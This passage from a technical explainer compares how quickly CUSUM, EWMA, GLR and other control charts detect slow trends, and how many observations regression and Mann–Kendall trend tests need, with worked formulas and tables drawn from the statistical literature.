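With a slope of 0.01 and an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500, the formula gives a delay of 72 observations, but Gan's chart has a delay of only 52.7. The chart can appear to beat the theoretical optimum because the theorem, like Lorden's, is only asymptotic, and an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500 is far from the limit.

The same thing happens with steps, where the numbers are easier to follow. The software company SAS tabulates run lengths for an upward CUSUM with k = 0.5. With thresholds of 4, 5 and 6, the ARL<sub>0</sub> is 335, 931 and 2,553, and the average delay for a step of 1σ is 8.4, 10.4 and 12.4 observations. The step formula gives 11.6, 13.7 and 15.7, which is about 3.3 too many each time. Liang and colleagues write the classical formula with a constant subtracted from the logarithm, then drop the constant because it makes no difference in the limit, but it makes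 a considerable difference at practical values of the ARL<sub>0</sub>.

For slow trends the missing term is larger. A chart that detects a slow trend combines many observations, so its value today rests on nearly the same data as its value yesterday. If it combines about n observations, it gets a fresh chance of a false alarm only about once every n observations. In a stretch of 500 observations it has roughly 500/n independent chances of going wrong, where the argument behind the formula allows for 500. That suggests a rough correction:

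$$n \approx \left(\frac{6\,\log(\mathrm{ARL}_0/n)}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The delay n now appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve for it by trial and error. No theorem supports this version, and the only good reason to use it is that it fits.

| Slope | Gan's chart, λ = 0.047 | Cube-root formula | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.3 | 15.5 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 52.7 | 72 | 51 |
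| 0.001 | 185 | 334 | 182 |
| 0.0001 | 424 | 1,551 | 436 |

The plain formula is nearly exact at a slope of 0.1 only by coincidence. A chart with λ = 0.047 averages over too many observations to detect so fast a trend quickly, and this delay happens to cancel the formula's error. Another of Gan's charts, with λ = 0.242, detects the same trend after 14.2 observations. For the charts with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 1,730, the corrected formula gives 59 observations at a slope of 0.01 and 230 at 0.001, both within 7% of the values for the EWMA chart with λ = 0.035.

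At the slowest slope the plain formula's answer of 1,551 observations is about three times the ARL<sub>0</sub>. No chart with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500 will wait that long, because noise will set it off first. The corrected version gives an estimate of where this problem begins. Chance accounts for about half of the alarms when the delay is half the ARL<sub>0</sub>, and solving for the slope gives

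$$\delta \approx \frac{5.8}{\mathrm{ARL}_0^{3/2}}.$$

With an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500, the boundary is a slope of about 0.0005σ per observation, which would move the mean by a quarter of a σ over 500 observations. Below this slope, an alarm is more likely to be false than true, even though the trend is real. Raising the ARL<sub>0</sub> to 2,000 makes the boundary slope eight times smaller. The alarm for a trend at the new boundary comes after about 1,000 observations, so the higher ARL<sub>0</sub> helps only an analyst who can wait for that many.

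### What do fewer false alarms cost?

In the cube-root formula, the delay grows with the cube root of log(ARL<sub>0</sub>), so the tolerance for false alarms has very little influence. Raising the ARL<sub>0</sub> from 500 to 5,000 increases log(ARL<sub>0</sub>) by 37%. By the formulas, this lengthens the delay by 37% for a step but only 11% for a trend.

Raising a CUSUM's threshold, h, delays detection of a moderately slow trend by a smaller percentage than detection of a step. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 has an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 737, according to SAS's table, and raising h to 9.66 increases it to 1,730. By Siegmund's approximation, this lengthens the delay in detecting a step of 0.5σ from 28.8 to 35.3 observations, or 23%. For a trend with a slope of 0.01, Gan and Zou's group calculated exact run lengths of 52.0 and 56.9 for these two charts, an increase of 9%.

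Raising the threshold is no longer a good trade-off when the trend is very slow. At a slope of 0.001, the same increase lengthens the average wait from 187 to 231 observations, or 24%. About a quarter of the alarms at the lower threshold were due to chance. The higher threshold prevents many of these, so those runs continue until the trend itself triggers an alarm. Part of the extra delay therefore reflects only the loss of early chance alarms.

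Tolerating more false alarms therefore speeds up detection only a little. By the formula, halving the delay for a trend this way would mean cutting the ARL<sub>0</sub> from 500 to about 2, or a false alarm at about every other observation.

### What shortens the delay?

The delay depends more on the slope than on the tolerance for false alarms. The slope δ is measured in units of σ, so less noisy measurements make the same trend steeper. Halving σ doubles δ and cuts the delay by 37%.

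Monitoring more streams of data also shortens the delay. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the squared slopes of all the drifting streams add up if their noise is independent, so eight streams with the same slope halve the delay. But this assumes the analyst knows which streams to combine. In their simulation, ten of the 100 streams drift with a slope of 0.01, and the procedure needs 54 observations to detect the drift without being told which ones they are. By the corrected formula, a chart on one drifting stream would need about 64, and a chart on the right ten about 31, so most of the gain is lost when the drifting streams are unknown. A version that learns from the data how many streams are drifting needs 39.

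Taking measurements more often helps only if the extra readings contain new information. For example, suppose an indicator moves by 0.01σ a month, where σ is the spread of a single monthly reading, and an analyst accepts one false alarm in 500 months, or about 42 years. The corrected formula gives a delay of 4.3 years if the analyst charts every monthly reading and 8.7 years if the analyst charts only each January's reading.

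However, a chart of yearly averages also takes 4.3 years to detect the trend, because each average contains all twelve readings. The gain comes from having twelve readings a year, and plotting them individually makes little difference. All these figures assume independent noise. If the noise is correlated from month to month, it can look like a trend, and the cube-root formula no longer holds.

Differencing the data makes a slow trend harder to detect. The difference between successive observations has a mean of zero before a linear trend and a mean of δ, the slope, during it, so differencing turns the trend into a step, which a standard CUSUM should handle. Cao and colleagues advise against differencing because the variance of a difference is twice that of a single observation, while its mean is only the small slope. In their example, from simulated aircraft engine data, the upward movement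 is plain in the original readings and almost invisible in the differences.

When a CUSUM adds up successive differences, the observations in between cancel, leaving the latest observation minus an earlier one. The chart then compares two noisy readings, much as a Shewhart chart compares one reading with the baseline, so it loses the averaging that made the CUSUM worth using.

### Trends that accelerate or fade

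A slow change need not be linear. Liang and colleagues consider a mean that grows exponentially, as infections do early in an epidemic. Suppose the baseline mean is a, in units of σ, and the mean is ae<sup>θj</sup> at j observations after the start. The average delay of the best rule is then approximately

$$n \approx \frac{1}{2\theta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{2\,\log(\mathrm{ARL}_0)}{a^2}\right).$$

The delay now depends on the logarithm of a logarithm of the ARL<sub>0</sub>. Liang and colleagues simulate a process with a = 0.001 and θ = 0.4, so the mean doubles every 1.7 observations. With an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 1,000, the formula gives a delay of 20.6 observations. Raising the ARL<sub>0</sub> to a million adds less than one observation to the delay, while starting from a mean ten times smaller adds about six.

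The growth rate θ matters far more, because halving it doubles the delay. In this example the alarm comes after about twelve doublings, so a process that doubles every week would take about twelve weeks to detect, and one that doubles every year would take about twelve years, if each doubling still spans only one or two observations.

An accelerating change is certain to be detected soon after it becomes visible, but not soon after it begins. In this example, the mean has moved by 0.05σ after ten observations, which no chart could distinguish from noise, and by 3σ after twenty. Each doubling of the shift roughly quadruples the accumulated information, so about three quarters of the evidence arrives during the last doubling before the alarm. The shift at alarm is between 3σ and 4σ here, compared with a fraction of a σ for a linear trend with a small slope.

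Liang and colleagues applied a related method to daily COVID-19 cases in Wayne County (Michigan), New York City and Hamilton County (Ohio). They began monitoring on 15 June 2021 and set the ARL<sub>0</sub> at 1,000 days. In all three places, their statistic stayed near zero for weeks, then rose almost vertically and crossed the threshold around late July. Nobody knows the exact day each wave began, so the detection delay can't be calculated.

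Liang and colleagues also analyse changes that fade, in which the mean jumps and then drifts back towards the baseline in proportion to 1/n<sup>θ</sup>, where θ is now the rate of decay. Each new observation carries less information than the one before, so waiting longer helps less and less. If the mean falls back as fast as 1/√n, the total information grows only as the logarithm of n, and they warn that detectors perform very poorly.

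The table shows how much stricter false-alarm limits lengthen the detection delay for each of the four kinds of change. The last column comes from the formulas, which overestimate the delays themselves when ARL<sub>0</sub> is this low.

| Change in the mean | How information grows | Extra delay if ARL<sub>0</sub> rises from 500 to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth (a = 0.001, θ = 0.4) | exponentially | 2% |
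| Linear trend | as n³ | 11% |
| Step | as n | 37% |
| Jump that fades as 1/n<sup>0.2</sup> | as n<sup>0.6</sup> | 69% |

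## Do charts designed for trends do better?

CUSUM and EWMA charts don't account for the shape of a change. Statisticians have designed several other charts specifically to detect linear trends.

### Fitting every possible trend

The most thorough of these charts is the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart, which searches over both the start and the slope of a trend, whereas a CUSUM searches only over the date of a step. After each observation, the GLR chart tries every possible start, finds the slope that best fits the data since then, and calculates the likelihood ratio for that trend. It signals when the largest ratio exceeds a limit.

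For normal data the search over slopes takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the trend began just before the latest m observations, and call them y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>m</sub>, in units of σ from the baseline. Under a trend of slope δ, the mean of y<sub>i</sub> is δi, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\delta i\,y_i - \frac{\delta^2 i^2}{2}\right).$$

This is a quadratic in δ, and it peaks at δ = Σiy<sub>i</sub>/Σi². Putting that slope back in and taking the best start gives the number the chart plots:

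$$G_n = \max_{1\le m\le n}\; \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} i\,y_i\right)^2}{2\sum_{i=1}^{m} i^2}.$$

The latest observation gets m times the weight of the first because the trend has shifted it the most. An analyst looking only for a rise ignores any candidate start time whose best-fitting slope is negative.

A short record reveals little about the shape of a change, as the ten observations in the earlier worked example show. The best-fitting trend starts when monitoring begins and has a slope of 0.14, with G = 3.90, so the data are about 49 times as probable under it as under no change. The best-fitting step, a jump to 1.03σ at the third observation, has G = 4.20. The data are therefore only 1.35 times as probable under the step as under the trend, which is too small a difference to choose between them.

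The number of possible starts to try grows with the record, reaching 1,000 after 1,000 observations, so analysts often consider only the latest W. *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream* (2022) uses such a window in a GLR chart for steps to limit the computation. The work per observation then stays constant, but the chart loses all evidence older than the window.

This loss can be serious for a slow trend. With W = 50, a slope of 0.001 takes more than 400 observations to move the mean by three standard errors of the window's average. A chart with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500 is more likely than not to give a false alarm in that time. The window should be at least as long as the delay the analyst expects.

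### How much faster is it?

The 2009 comparison that supplied the run lengths for an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 1,730 covered five charts: the EWMA, the CUSUM, a generalised EWMA, and GLR charts for steps and for trends. As the ARL<sub>0</sub> goes to infinity, the GLR trend chart performs best overall against linear trends. In simulations at practical values of the ARL<sub>0</sub>, the generalised EWMA also did well, giving balanced protection against trends of different slopes.

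The generalised EWMA runs averages with λ = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on simultaneously, so it has both long and short memories. It signals when any average, divided by its own standard deviation, crosses a common limit. Han and Tsung (2004), in *A generalized EWMA control chart*, proved that for very large ARL<sub>0</sub> it detects a step of any size faster than the best single EWMA. It also detects the step faster than the CUSUM unless the step is between about 0.78 and 1.38 times the size the CUSUM was tuned for.

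These rankings do not say how much time a trend chart saves over a well-tuned CUSUM, but the asymptotic formulas give an idea. Under a trend, a CUSUM's total starts to climb only once the mean has passed k, which takes k/δ observations. By observation n it has climbed by about δ(n − k/δ)²/2. The threshold h is roughly log(ARL<sub>0</sub>)/2k when false alarms are rare. Setting the climb equal to h and choosing the k that makes n smallest gives

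$$k = \left(\frac{\delta\,\log(\mathrm{ARL}_0)}{4}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad n \approx \left(\frac{6.75\,\log(\mathrm{ARL}_0)}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The formula for the best achievable delay has 6 in place of 6.75. Because the delay depends on the cube root of this number, the well-tuned CUSUM is only 4% slower. For a slope of 0.01 and an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500, the best k is 0.25, and the formulas give a delay of 75 observations for the CUSUM and 72 for the best achievable. Both formulas overestimate the delay when ARL<sub>0</sub> is this low. The real gap could be even smaller, because a chart that checks for many trends will fit pure noise well more often and so needs a higher limit.

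Tuning the CUSUM doesn't require a precise guess of the slope either. The best k is proportional to the cube root of the slope δ, so a guess wrong by a factor of eight makes k wrong by a factor of two. By the same calculation, the delay is 11% longer if k is half its best value and 14% longer if k is double.

A GLR chart for steps also needs no tuning and has the same 6.75 in its formula, but it dates the change less accurately. The step that best fits a steady trend covers only the last two thirds of it, so a trend detected after 75 observations appears to have begun 25 observations later than it did.

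*A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean* (Xu, Wang and Reynolds, 2013) develops a GLR chart for linear trends. Xu's dissertation, *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, compares this chart with the GLR chart for step changes and finds that the trend chart detects trends sooner and estimates their start more accurately over a wide range of slopes. The analyst sets only the control limit, and at the alarm the chart estimates both the start and the slope of the trend.

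A GLR chart is useful because the analyst doesn't have to choose k, but it is slower than a CUSUM with a well-chosen k. In *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, Han and Tsung (2005) simulated means that rise and then level off, using charts with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of about 870. When the mean settled at 0.625σ, a CUSUM tuned for a step of 1σ needed 24.0 observations to detect the change, and a GLR chart looking for the correct shape needed 29.7. When the mean settled at 3.75σ, the CUSUM needed 2.4 and the GLR chart 1.95. According to their theorems, the GLR chart should be faster in both cases. Han and Tsung attribute the discrepancy to an ARL<sub>0</sub> that is not large enough.

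Knoth (2023), in *New CUSUM Charts, the GLR Procedure and the Parabolic Mask*, argues that the GLR procedure should be used more in routine monitoring. The recommendation is for step changes of unknown size, where a fixed CUSUM can be badly mistuned. The GLR procedure has less advantage over a fixed CUSUM when the change is a slow linear trend.

### Simpler trend detectors

Some users of Shewhart charts add a rule that signals when several points in a row rise, usually six or seven. Davis and Woodall studied the rule's performance under a linear trend in 1988. The rule is weak, as a short calculation shows. Six independent observations can come in 720 orders, and only one of these rises throughout. Because rising runs overlap, the average wait for the first is a little longer, at 840 observations. With a slope of 0.01σ per observation, the average falls only to about 780, by which time the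 mean has moved nearly 8σ. A plain Shewhart chart detects that trend in about 100 observations. The rule is slow because it compares each point only with its neighbours, so how far the mean has already moved makes no difference.

Another proposal is the double EWMA, an EWMA of an EWMA. The second average lags further behind a trend than the first, so the gap between the two gives an estimate of the slope. *A Double EWMA Control Chart for the Individuals* (Abreu and Schaffer, 2017) uses this estimate to forecast the next observation and plots the forecast.

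They conclude that their chart works better than the alternatives for small trends, but it has little or no advantage in their own simulations. With an ARL<sub>0</sub> of about 370 and the best of the four values of λ they tried for each chart at each slope, the ordinary EWMA needs 29.0 observations to detect a slope of 0.025, and the forecast chart needs 29.4. The EWMA remains slightly faster up to a slope of 0.2. The forecast chart is faster at steeper slopes, by at most about 5%.

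A third design does much worse on slow trends. In *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026) place the control limits around a forecast, the EWMA of all earlier observations, and check whether the next observation falls inside them. They intend the chart for data whose successive observations are correlated, and write that the moving limits make it more sensitive to gradual drifts.

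The opposite is true for a slow linear trend, because the limits follow the data. The forecast eventually trails the mean by a constant δ/λ, where δ is the slope. With δ = 0.01σ and λ = 0.2, the gap settles at 0.05σ however far the mean moves, so the chance of an alarm hardly changes. The "window" in the chart's name is a period after each alarm during which the chart ignores further signals. It reduces repeated alarms but does not make the first one come sooner. Louw and colleagues tested the chart mainly on moderate and large drifts, to which it is better suited.

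### Why new charts often look better than they are

Knoth and colleagues reviewed a large family of charts that feed one average or total into another, including the double EWMA, and found no good reason to use any of them. They argue that these charts appear better in published comparisons because the comparisons tend to use weak alternatives and test only changes that are present when monitoring begins.

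When a double EWMA is compared with a weak competitor, that competitor is usually an ordinary EWMA with the same λ. Averaging twice lengthens the chart's memory, so a fair comparison uses an ordinary EWMA with a λ about half as large. For a step of 0.22σ present from the start and an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 200, a double EWMA with λ = 0.1 takes about 57 observations to signal. An ordinary EWMA takes 69 with the same λ and about 57 with λ = 0.05.

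The same effect appears for trends in Abreu and Schaffer's simulations. At a slope of 0.025, the double EWMA with λ = 0.2 signals after 29.4 observations, faster than the EWMA with the same λ (30.8) but slower than the EWMA with λ = 0.1 (29.0).

The other habit hides a defect in how the double EWMA weights the data. An observation that is a steps old has the weight

$$\lambda^2 (a+1)(1-\lambda)^a.$$

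With λ = 0.1, the newest observation has a weight of 1%, and the weights rise with age to a peak of 3.9% for observations eight and nine steps old. In an ordinary EWMA with λ = 0.05, the newest observation has the largest weight, 5%.

The double EWMA's heavier weighting of older observations hardly matters if the change is present from the first observation, because all the data then contain the shift. If the change comes after a long stable period, the heavily weighted observations are initially those from before the change. Five observations after the change, the double EWMA puts only 11% of its weight on new data, compared with 23% for the ordinary EWMA. After ten observations the shares are 30% and 40%, and after twenty they are nearly equal.

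The table gives Knoth and colleagues' average delays for a step at observation 100. They also tested a triple EWMA, which averages a third time. All three charts have an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 200 and about the same variance.

| Size of step | EWMA, λ = 0.05 | Double EWMA, λ = 0.1 | Triple EWMA, λ = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22σ | 64.6 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| 0.67σ | 15.3 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| 1.1σ | 8.4 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
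| 2.2σ | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 4.5σ | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The double EWMA takes almost twice as long to detect the largest step, but only 2% longer to detect the smallest. Detecting a small step takes dozens of observations, and by then most of the weight is on observations made after the step. The extra delay should also be small for a slow trend, so the double EWMA only adds unnecessary complexity there. If the process might also jump, the double EWMA is a worse choice because it detects large steps more slowly.

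A more extreme chart, the double progressive mean, averages all the running averages since monitoring began, so the oldest observations weigh most. It detects a step of 0.25σ present from the start in 32 observations. An EWMA with λ = 0.05 needs 49, but one with λ = 0.007 needs only 30. Knoth and colleagues find that the double progressive mean is practically unable to detect changes that come late, which include slow trends that begin years after monitoring starts.

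Zwetsloot and colleagues state the general rule that older data should never get more weight than newer data. The GLR chart for a trend follows this rule because it gives newer observations more weight.

### Should a chart ignore small shifts?

In all these comparisons, the best chart is the one that detects the smallest change soonest. Knoth and colleagues question that goal, and in 2019 Woodall and Faltin argued that charts should not signal shifts too small to matter. A change of operator or season can shift a process by a real but harmless amount. Investigating all these shifts wastes effort, and adjusting the process in response can make it more variable.

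*Optimized control charts using indifference regions* sets out an alternative that divides possible shifts into three regions. Shifts up to a size δ<sub>0</sub> are acceptable and count as in control. Shifts larger than δ<sub>1</sub> are out of control, and the chart should detect them quickly. Between them is an indifference region, where an alarm is acceptable but not required. For a CUSUM, the best reference value is the midpoint, k = (δ<sub>0</sub> + δ<sub>1</sub>)/2. The analyst then sets the threshold to give a tolerable average run length when the mean has shifted by δ<sub>0</sub>, the largest acceptable shift, instead of when it is at the baseline.

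Suppose shifts up to 0.5σ are acceptable and shifts above 1σ are not. Then k is 0.75, and a threshold of 4.42 gives an average run length of 100 when the mean is at 0.5σ. By Siegmund's approximation, a chart for increases would signal about once every 3,900 observations with the mean at the baseline, and would detect a step to 1σ in about 15 observations.

One objection to ignoring small shifts is that a small shift may be the start of a large one. A step of 0.3σ that is harmless today will still be harmless next year, but a trend that has reached 0.3σ will keep growing. Ignoring it leaves the analyst less time to respond.

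The delay from using a less sensitive chart depends on the slope. Among the CUSUM charts with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 1,730, the one with k = 0.75 detects a slope of 0.01 about 12 observations later than the one with k = 0.25. The mean has then moved by 0.69σ instead of 0.57σ, which is still well below 1σ. At a slope of 0.001, the difference is 86 observations, or about seven years of monthly data, but the mean has moved by only 0.32σ when the less sensitive chart signals, which is within the acceptable region.

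Ignoring small shifts is therefore reasonable for trends too, provided the limits allow for the time a remedy takes. Suppose harm begins at 1σ, the mean drifts by 0.01σ per observation, and the remedy takes 40 observations. The mean will move another 0.4σ after the alarm, so the chart has to signal by the time the shift reaches 0.6σ, and δ<sub>1</sub> should be no higher than that.

Setting this margin requires an estimate of the slope, and an early alarm provides only a rough one. Even if the start is known exactly, a slope estimated from 55 observations has a standard error of about 0.004. If the true slope is 0.01, an estimate within one standard error of it could imply that the mean reaches 1σ anywhere from 70 to 170 observations after the start.

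## How much data does a trend test need?

A control chart needs a baseline, and many series don't have one. A new statistic, for example, may have been drifting since its first entry. The analyst then has to estimate the starting level and the slope from the same data, which makes the slope estimate less precise. After 55 observations, the standard error of the slope is about 0.008σ, twice as large as with a known baseline. Trend tests are designed for this situation and use the whole record to date to check whether the series rises or falls more than noise would explain.

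### Regression and the Mann–Kendall test

The most familiar trend test fits a straight line by least squares and checks whether its slope differs from zero. For n equally spaced observations with independent noise, the standard error of the slope per observation is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{12}\,\sigma}{n^{3/2}}.$$

The analyst divides the estimated slope by this standard error and reports a trend if the ratio lies beyond about ±2, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Doubling the length of the record divides the standard error by 2.8. In the 1987 handbook *Statistical Methods for Environmental Pollution Monitoring*, Gilbert warns that the test can find a slope where none exists if the data have seasonal cycles, are far from normal or are correlated over time.

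The Mann–Kendall test uses only the order of the values, so it doesn't require normally distributed data or a straight-line trend. It compares every observation with every later one, and its score S is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs.

Five yearly readings of 10, 12, 11, 14 and 17 form ten pairs. Nine pairs rise and one falls (from 12 to 11), so the score S, rises minus falls, is 8. If there is no trend and the readings are independent, all 120 possible orders are equally likely. One order has no falling pair and four have exactly one, so the chance of a score of 8 or more is 5/120, or 0.042. An analyst looking only for a rise would report a trend at the 5% level, but one who would also have reported a fall must double the probability to 0.083 and would not. Gilbert describes a monitoring station with the same score from five values and advises watching it carefully.

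For longer records, a normal approximation replaces the counting. If there is no trend and no values are tied, S has a mean of zero and a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. The analyst moves S one unit closer to zero and divides it by its standard deviation. In the example, this gives 7/4.08 = 1.71 and a one-sided probability of 0.043, already close to the exact figure. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's software guide *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend* sets the minimum at four values. Even four values that rise throughout have a one-sided probability of 1/24, so a two-sided test at the 5% level can never detect a trend with only four.

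The score doesn't measure the slope, so analysts usually report it with Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of observations. In the example, Sen's slope is 1.71 a year and the least-squares slope is 1.6. If someone mistypes the last value as 170, the least-squares slope rises to 32.2, but Sen's slope rises only to 2.5 and S doesn't change. Even with this protection against errors, the Mann–Kendall test needs only about 1.5% more observations than regression to detect the same slope in long records with normal noise. For data with a seasonal cycle, the seasonal version of the test compares each month only with the same month in other years, then adds up the scores.

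### Correlated noise looks like a trend

Both tests, in these simple forms, assume independent noise. In many real series, a high reading tends to follow another high reading because whatever raised the first has not yet worn off. The autocorrelation φ is the correlation between the noise in consecutive observations. When φ is positive, the noise drifts up and down, and a drift that lasts for much of a short record looks like a trend.

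In the usual model of autocorrelated noise, each value is φ times the previous one plus a new random term. The standard error of a slope from a long record is then √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) times what it would be with independent noise of the same variance. For φ = 0.5 this factor is 1.73, and an analyst who ignores it and tests at the 5% level will find a trend in about 26% of long records that have none.

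The Mann–Kendall test is hardly better. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, prove that its false alarm rate can differ from the nominal rate however long the record is. The test's null hypothesis is that the observations are independent and identically distributed, so dependence alone can lead to a rejection. Their formula for the variance of the score gives a false alarm rate of about 25% for normal data with φ = 0.5.

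To correct for this, they divide the score by an estimate of its standard deviation that allows for the dependence, then compare the result with the values obtained by shuffling the data many times. The false alarm rate is exact if the data are independent, and approaches the intended level in long records if the dependence fades fast enough. Hirsch and Slack (1984) tested an older correction, their version of the seasonal test, in *A nonparametric trend test for seasonal data with serial dependence*. In simulations, it kept its false alarm rate except with strongly persistent noise, such as some monthly series with φ above 0.6, or with records of only about five years.

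Romano and Tirlea also construct a series that rises by one unit at almost every step but very occasionally drops by so much that it falls in the long run. A record that lies between two drops rises at every step. Any trend test would detect an upward trend in it, and an analyst who extrapolated that trend would be wrong about the long-run direction of the process.

### How many years does it take?

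Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how long atmospheric scientists must measure ozone or ultraviolet radiation before a trend shows. Their formula for monthly data gives the number of years n needed for a 90% chance of detecting a trend at the 5% level:

$$n = \left[\,3.3\;\frac{\sigma}{b}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}}\;\right]^{2/3}.$$

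Here b is the slope per year, in the same units as σ, while σ and φ describe the monthly noise. For the estimated slope to have a 90% chance of exceeding two standard errors, the true slope must be about 3.3 standard errors, because a normal variable falls more than 1.3 standard deviations below its mean only 10% of the time. A record of n years has 12n observations. Multiplying the standard error of the monthly slope by 12 gives that of the yearly slope, 12√12 σ/(12n)<sup>3/2</sup>, which simplifies to σ/n<sup>3/2</sup>. Setting b equal to 3.3 of these standard errors, enlarged for autocorrelation, and solving for n gives the formula.

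In monthly data with a σ of 10%, a trend of 5% a decade, or 0.5% a year, takes 66<sup>2/3</sup> = 16.3 years to detect if there is no autocorrelation. With an autocorrelation of φ = 0.5, the formula gives 23.6 years, and Weatherhead and colleagues list 23.4. By then the mean has moved nearly 12%, or 1.2σ.

Information about a slope grows with the cube of the observation time, as it does for control charts, so the time needed to detect a slope is inversely proportional to the slope raised to the power of two thirds. A slope ten times gentler therefore takes 4.6 times as long to detect.

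With yearly data, the twelves no longer cancel, so the standard error of the yearly slope is √12 σ/n<sup>3/2</sup> and the constant in the formula becomes 3.3 × √12, or about 11.4. With the same σ and φ per observation, the wait is about 2.3 (12<sup>1/3</sup>) times as long as with monthly data. The table gives Weatherhead and colleagues' monthly figures and yearly figures calculated from this version of the formula.

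| Slope per year | Monthly data, φ = 0 | Monthly data, φ = 0.5 | Yearly data, φ = 0 | Yearly data, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 6.5 years | 9.2 years | 15 years | 21 years |
| 0.1σ | 10.3 | 14.7 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.05σ | 16.3 | 23.4 | 37 | 54 |
| 0.01σ | 47.8 | 68.7 | 109 | 158 |

The yearly columns apply to data with one reading a year that is as noisy as a single monthly reading, such as a survey held every January. Yearly averages of monthly readings show the trend about as soon as the monthly data do, as is also the case with control charts. The value of φ depends on the time between readings. Monthly noise with φ = 0.5 has almost no correlation left after a year, so a φ of 0.5 between yearly readings describes far more persistent noise. Someone who kept only the January readings from that monthly series would wait 37 years to detect the trend, instead of 23.4 years with all the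 monthly readings.

These waits are longer than those of control charts. At a slope of 0.01σ per observation, the yearly formula requires 109 observations, while Gan's EWMA chart with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500 signals after 53 on average. Most of the difference arises because the two figures measure different things. The formula's requirement falls to 69 observations if the analyst knows the baseline before the trend begins, and to 49 if a 50% chance of detection is also enough.

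The formula requires values for σ and φ, and φ is hard to estimate from a short record. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that it would take 13.6 years to detect a trend of 0.3% a year. The 95% interval for that time is 9 to 20 years if φ is estimated from two years of data, and 11 to 17 years if it is estimated from five.

The time needed to detect a trend depends on the choice of series. Detecting a trend of 5% a decade in surface ozone takes an estimated 12 years at Cape Grim in Tasmania, where σ is 3.4%, and 56 years in Samoa, where σ is 29.4%. But the least noisy series is not always the best choice, because the expected trend can differ between sites. For ultraviolet radiation, a trend of 5% a decade would take 17 years to detect in Tallahassee and 20 in Detroit. Scientists expected radiation to change faster at northern sites, however,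 and detecting the trend expected at each site would take 26 years in Detroit and 33 in Tallahassee.

### What a new instrument does to the record

If a record lasts decades, the original instrument will probably be replaced along the way. A replacement that reads slightly higher puts a step into the data, and so does a new laboratory or a reworded survey question. The analyst usually knows when the change happened but not how large the step is, and has to estimate its size along with the slope.

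Weatherhead and colleagues calculate the cost. If a fraction τ of the record precedes the step, the wait grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\left[1-3\tau(1-\tau)\right]^{1/3}}.$$

The factor is largest when the step falls in the middle of the record, where it most resembles a trend. The formula then gives 1.59, and more exact calculations give 1.55 to 1.59 unless φ is high. For example, for a trend of 1% a year with σ = 10% and φ = 0.2, the wait is 11.9 years without a step, 15.7 years with a step a quarter or three quarters of the way through, and 18.9 years with one halfway.

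Leaving the step out of the model is worse, because it biases the estimated trend. With uncorrelated noise, a step of size d that occurs a fraction τ of the way through an n-year record adds about 6τ(1 − τ)d/n to the estimated yearly slope. An instrument change that raises readings by 5% halfway through a 16-year record therefore creates a false trend of about 0.47% a year, almost as large as the example trend that takes 16 years to detect.

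A sudden step in the data can look like a steady trend. A straight line fitted to ultraviolet readings from Albuquerque for 1978 to 1990 falls by 0.85% a year, four times its standard error. When the model includes a step in September 1986, the step accounts for a drop of about 9%, and the remaining slope is a rise of 0.1% a year with a standard error of 0.32%. Weatherhead and colleagues don't know what caused the step. If it was a real local change, the drop deserves attention, but whatever the cause, the data don't support a steady decline.

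Running the old and new instruments side by side avoids most of the delay caused by changing instruments. For a ten-year record with φ = 0.5 and a switch halfway, an unknown step in the readings makes the standard error of the slope 1.8 times as large. If the overlap measures the step to within a third of the fresh noise in one month's reading, the factor falls to 1.2, and the time needed to detect the trend increases by about 13% instead of 48%. Gilbert suggests storing duplicate samples so that a new laboratory can analyse some of the old material, provided it doesn't change in storage.

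### Why not repeat the test every year?

The formula of Weatherhead and colleagues applies to a single test at the end of a planned record. In practice, an agency that publishes an indicator will update the trend every year and report it as soon as it becomes significant, and each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where doctors want to stop as soon as one treatment is clearly better. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how repeated tests on accumulating data raise the chance of a significant result when there is no real effect. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for a comparison of two means, tested at the 5% level each time.

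| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would for independent tests, ten of which would give 40%, because each new test reuses the earlier data. It still approaches 100%, because the running average of pure noise, measured in standard errors, keeps making larger excursions that eventually cross any fixed limit. Under the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest excursions keep returning to about √(2 log log t) standard errors after t observations, which is only 2.3 at a million observations.

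Repeated testing raises the false alarm rate somewhat more for slopes than for means, because successive slope estimates are less correlated. When a record doubles in length, the correlation between the old and new estimates, each measured in standard errors, is 0.71 for the mean but only 0.35 for the slope. By a standard approximation, someone who tests yearly data for a trend every year from the 10th to the 30th will get a false alarm in somewhat more than a quarter of records with no trend.

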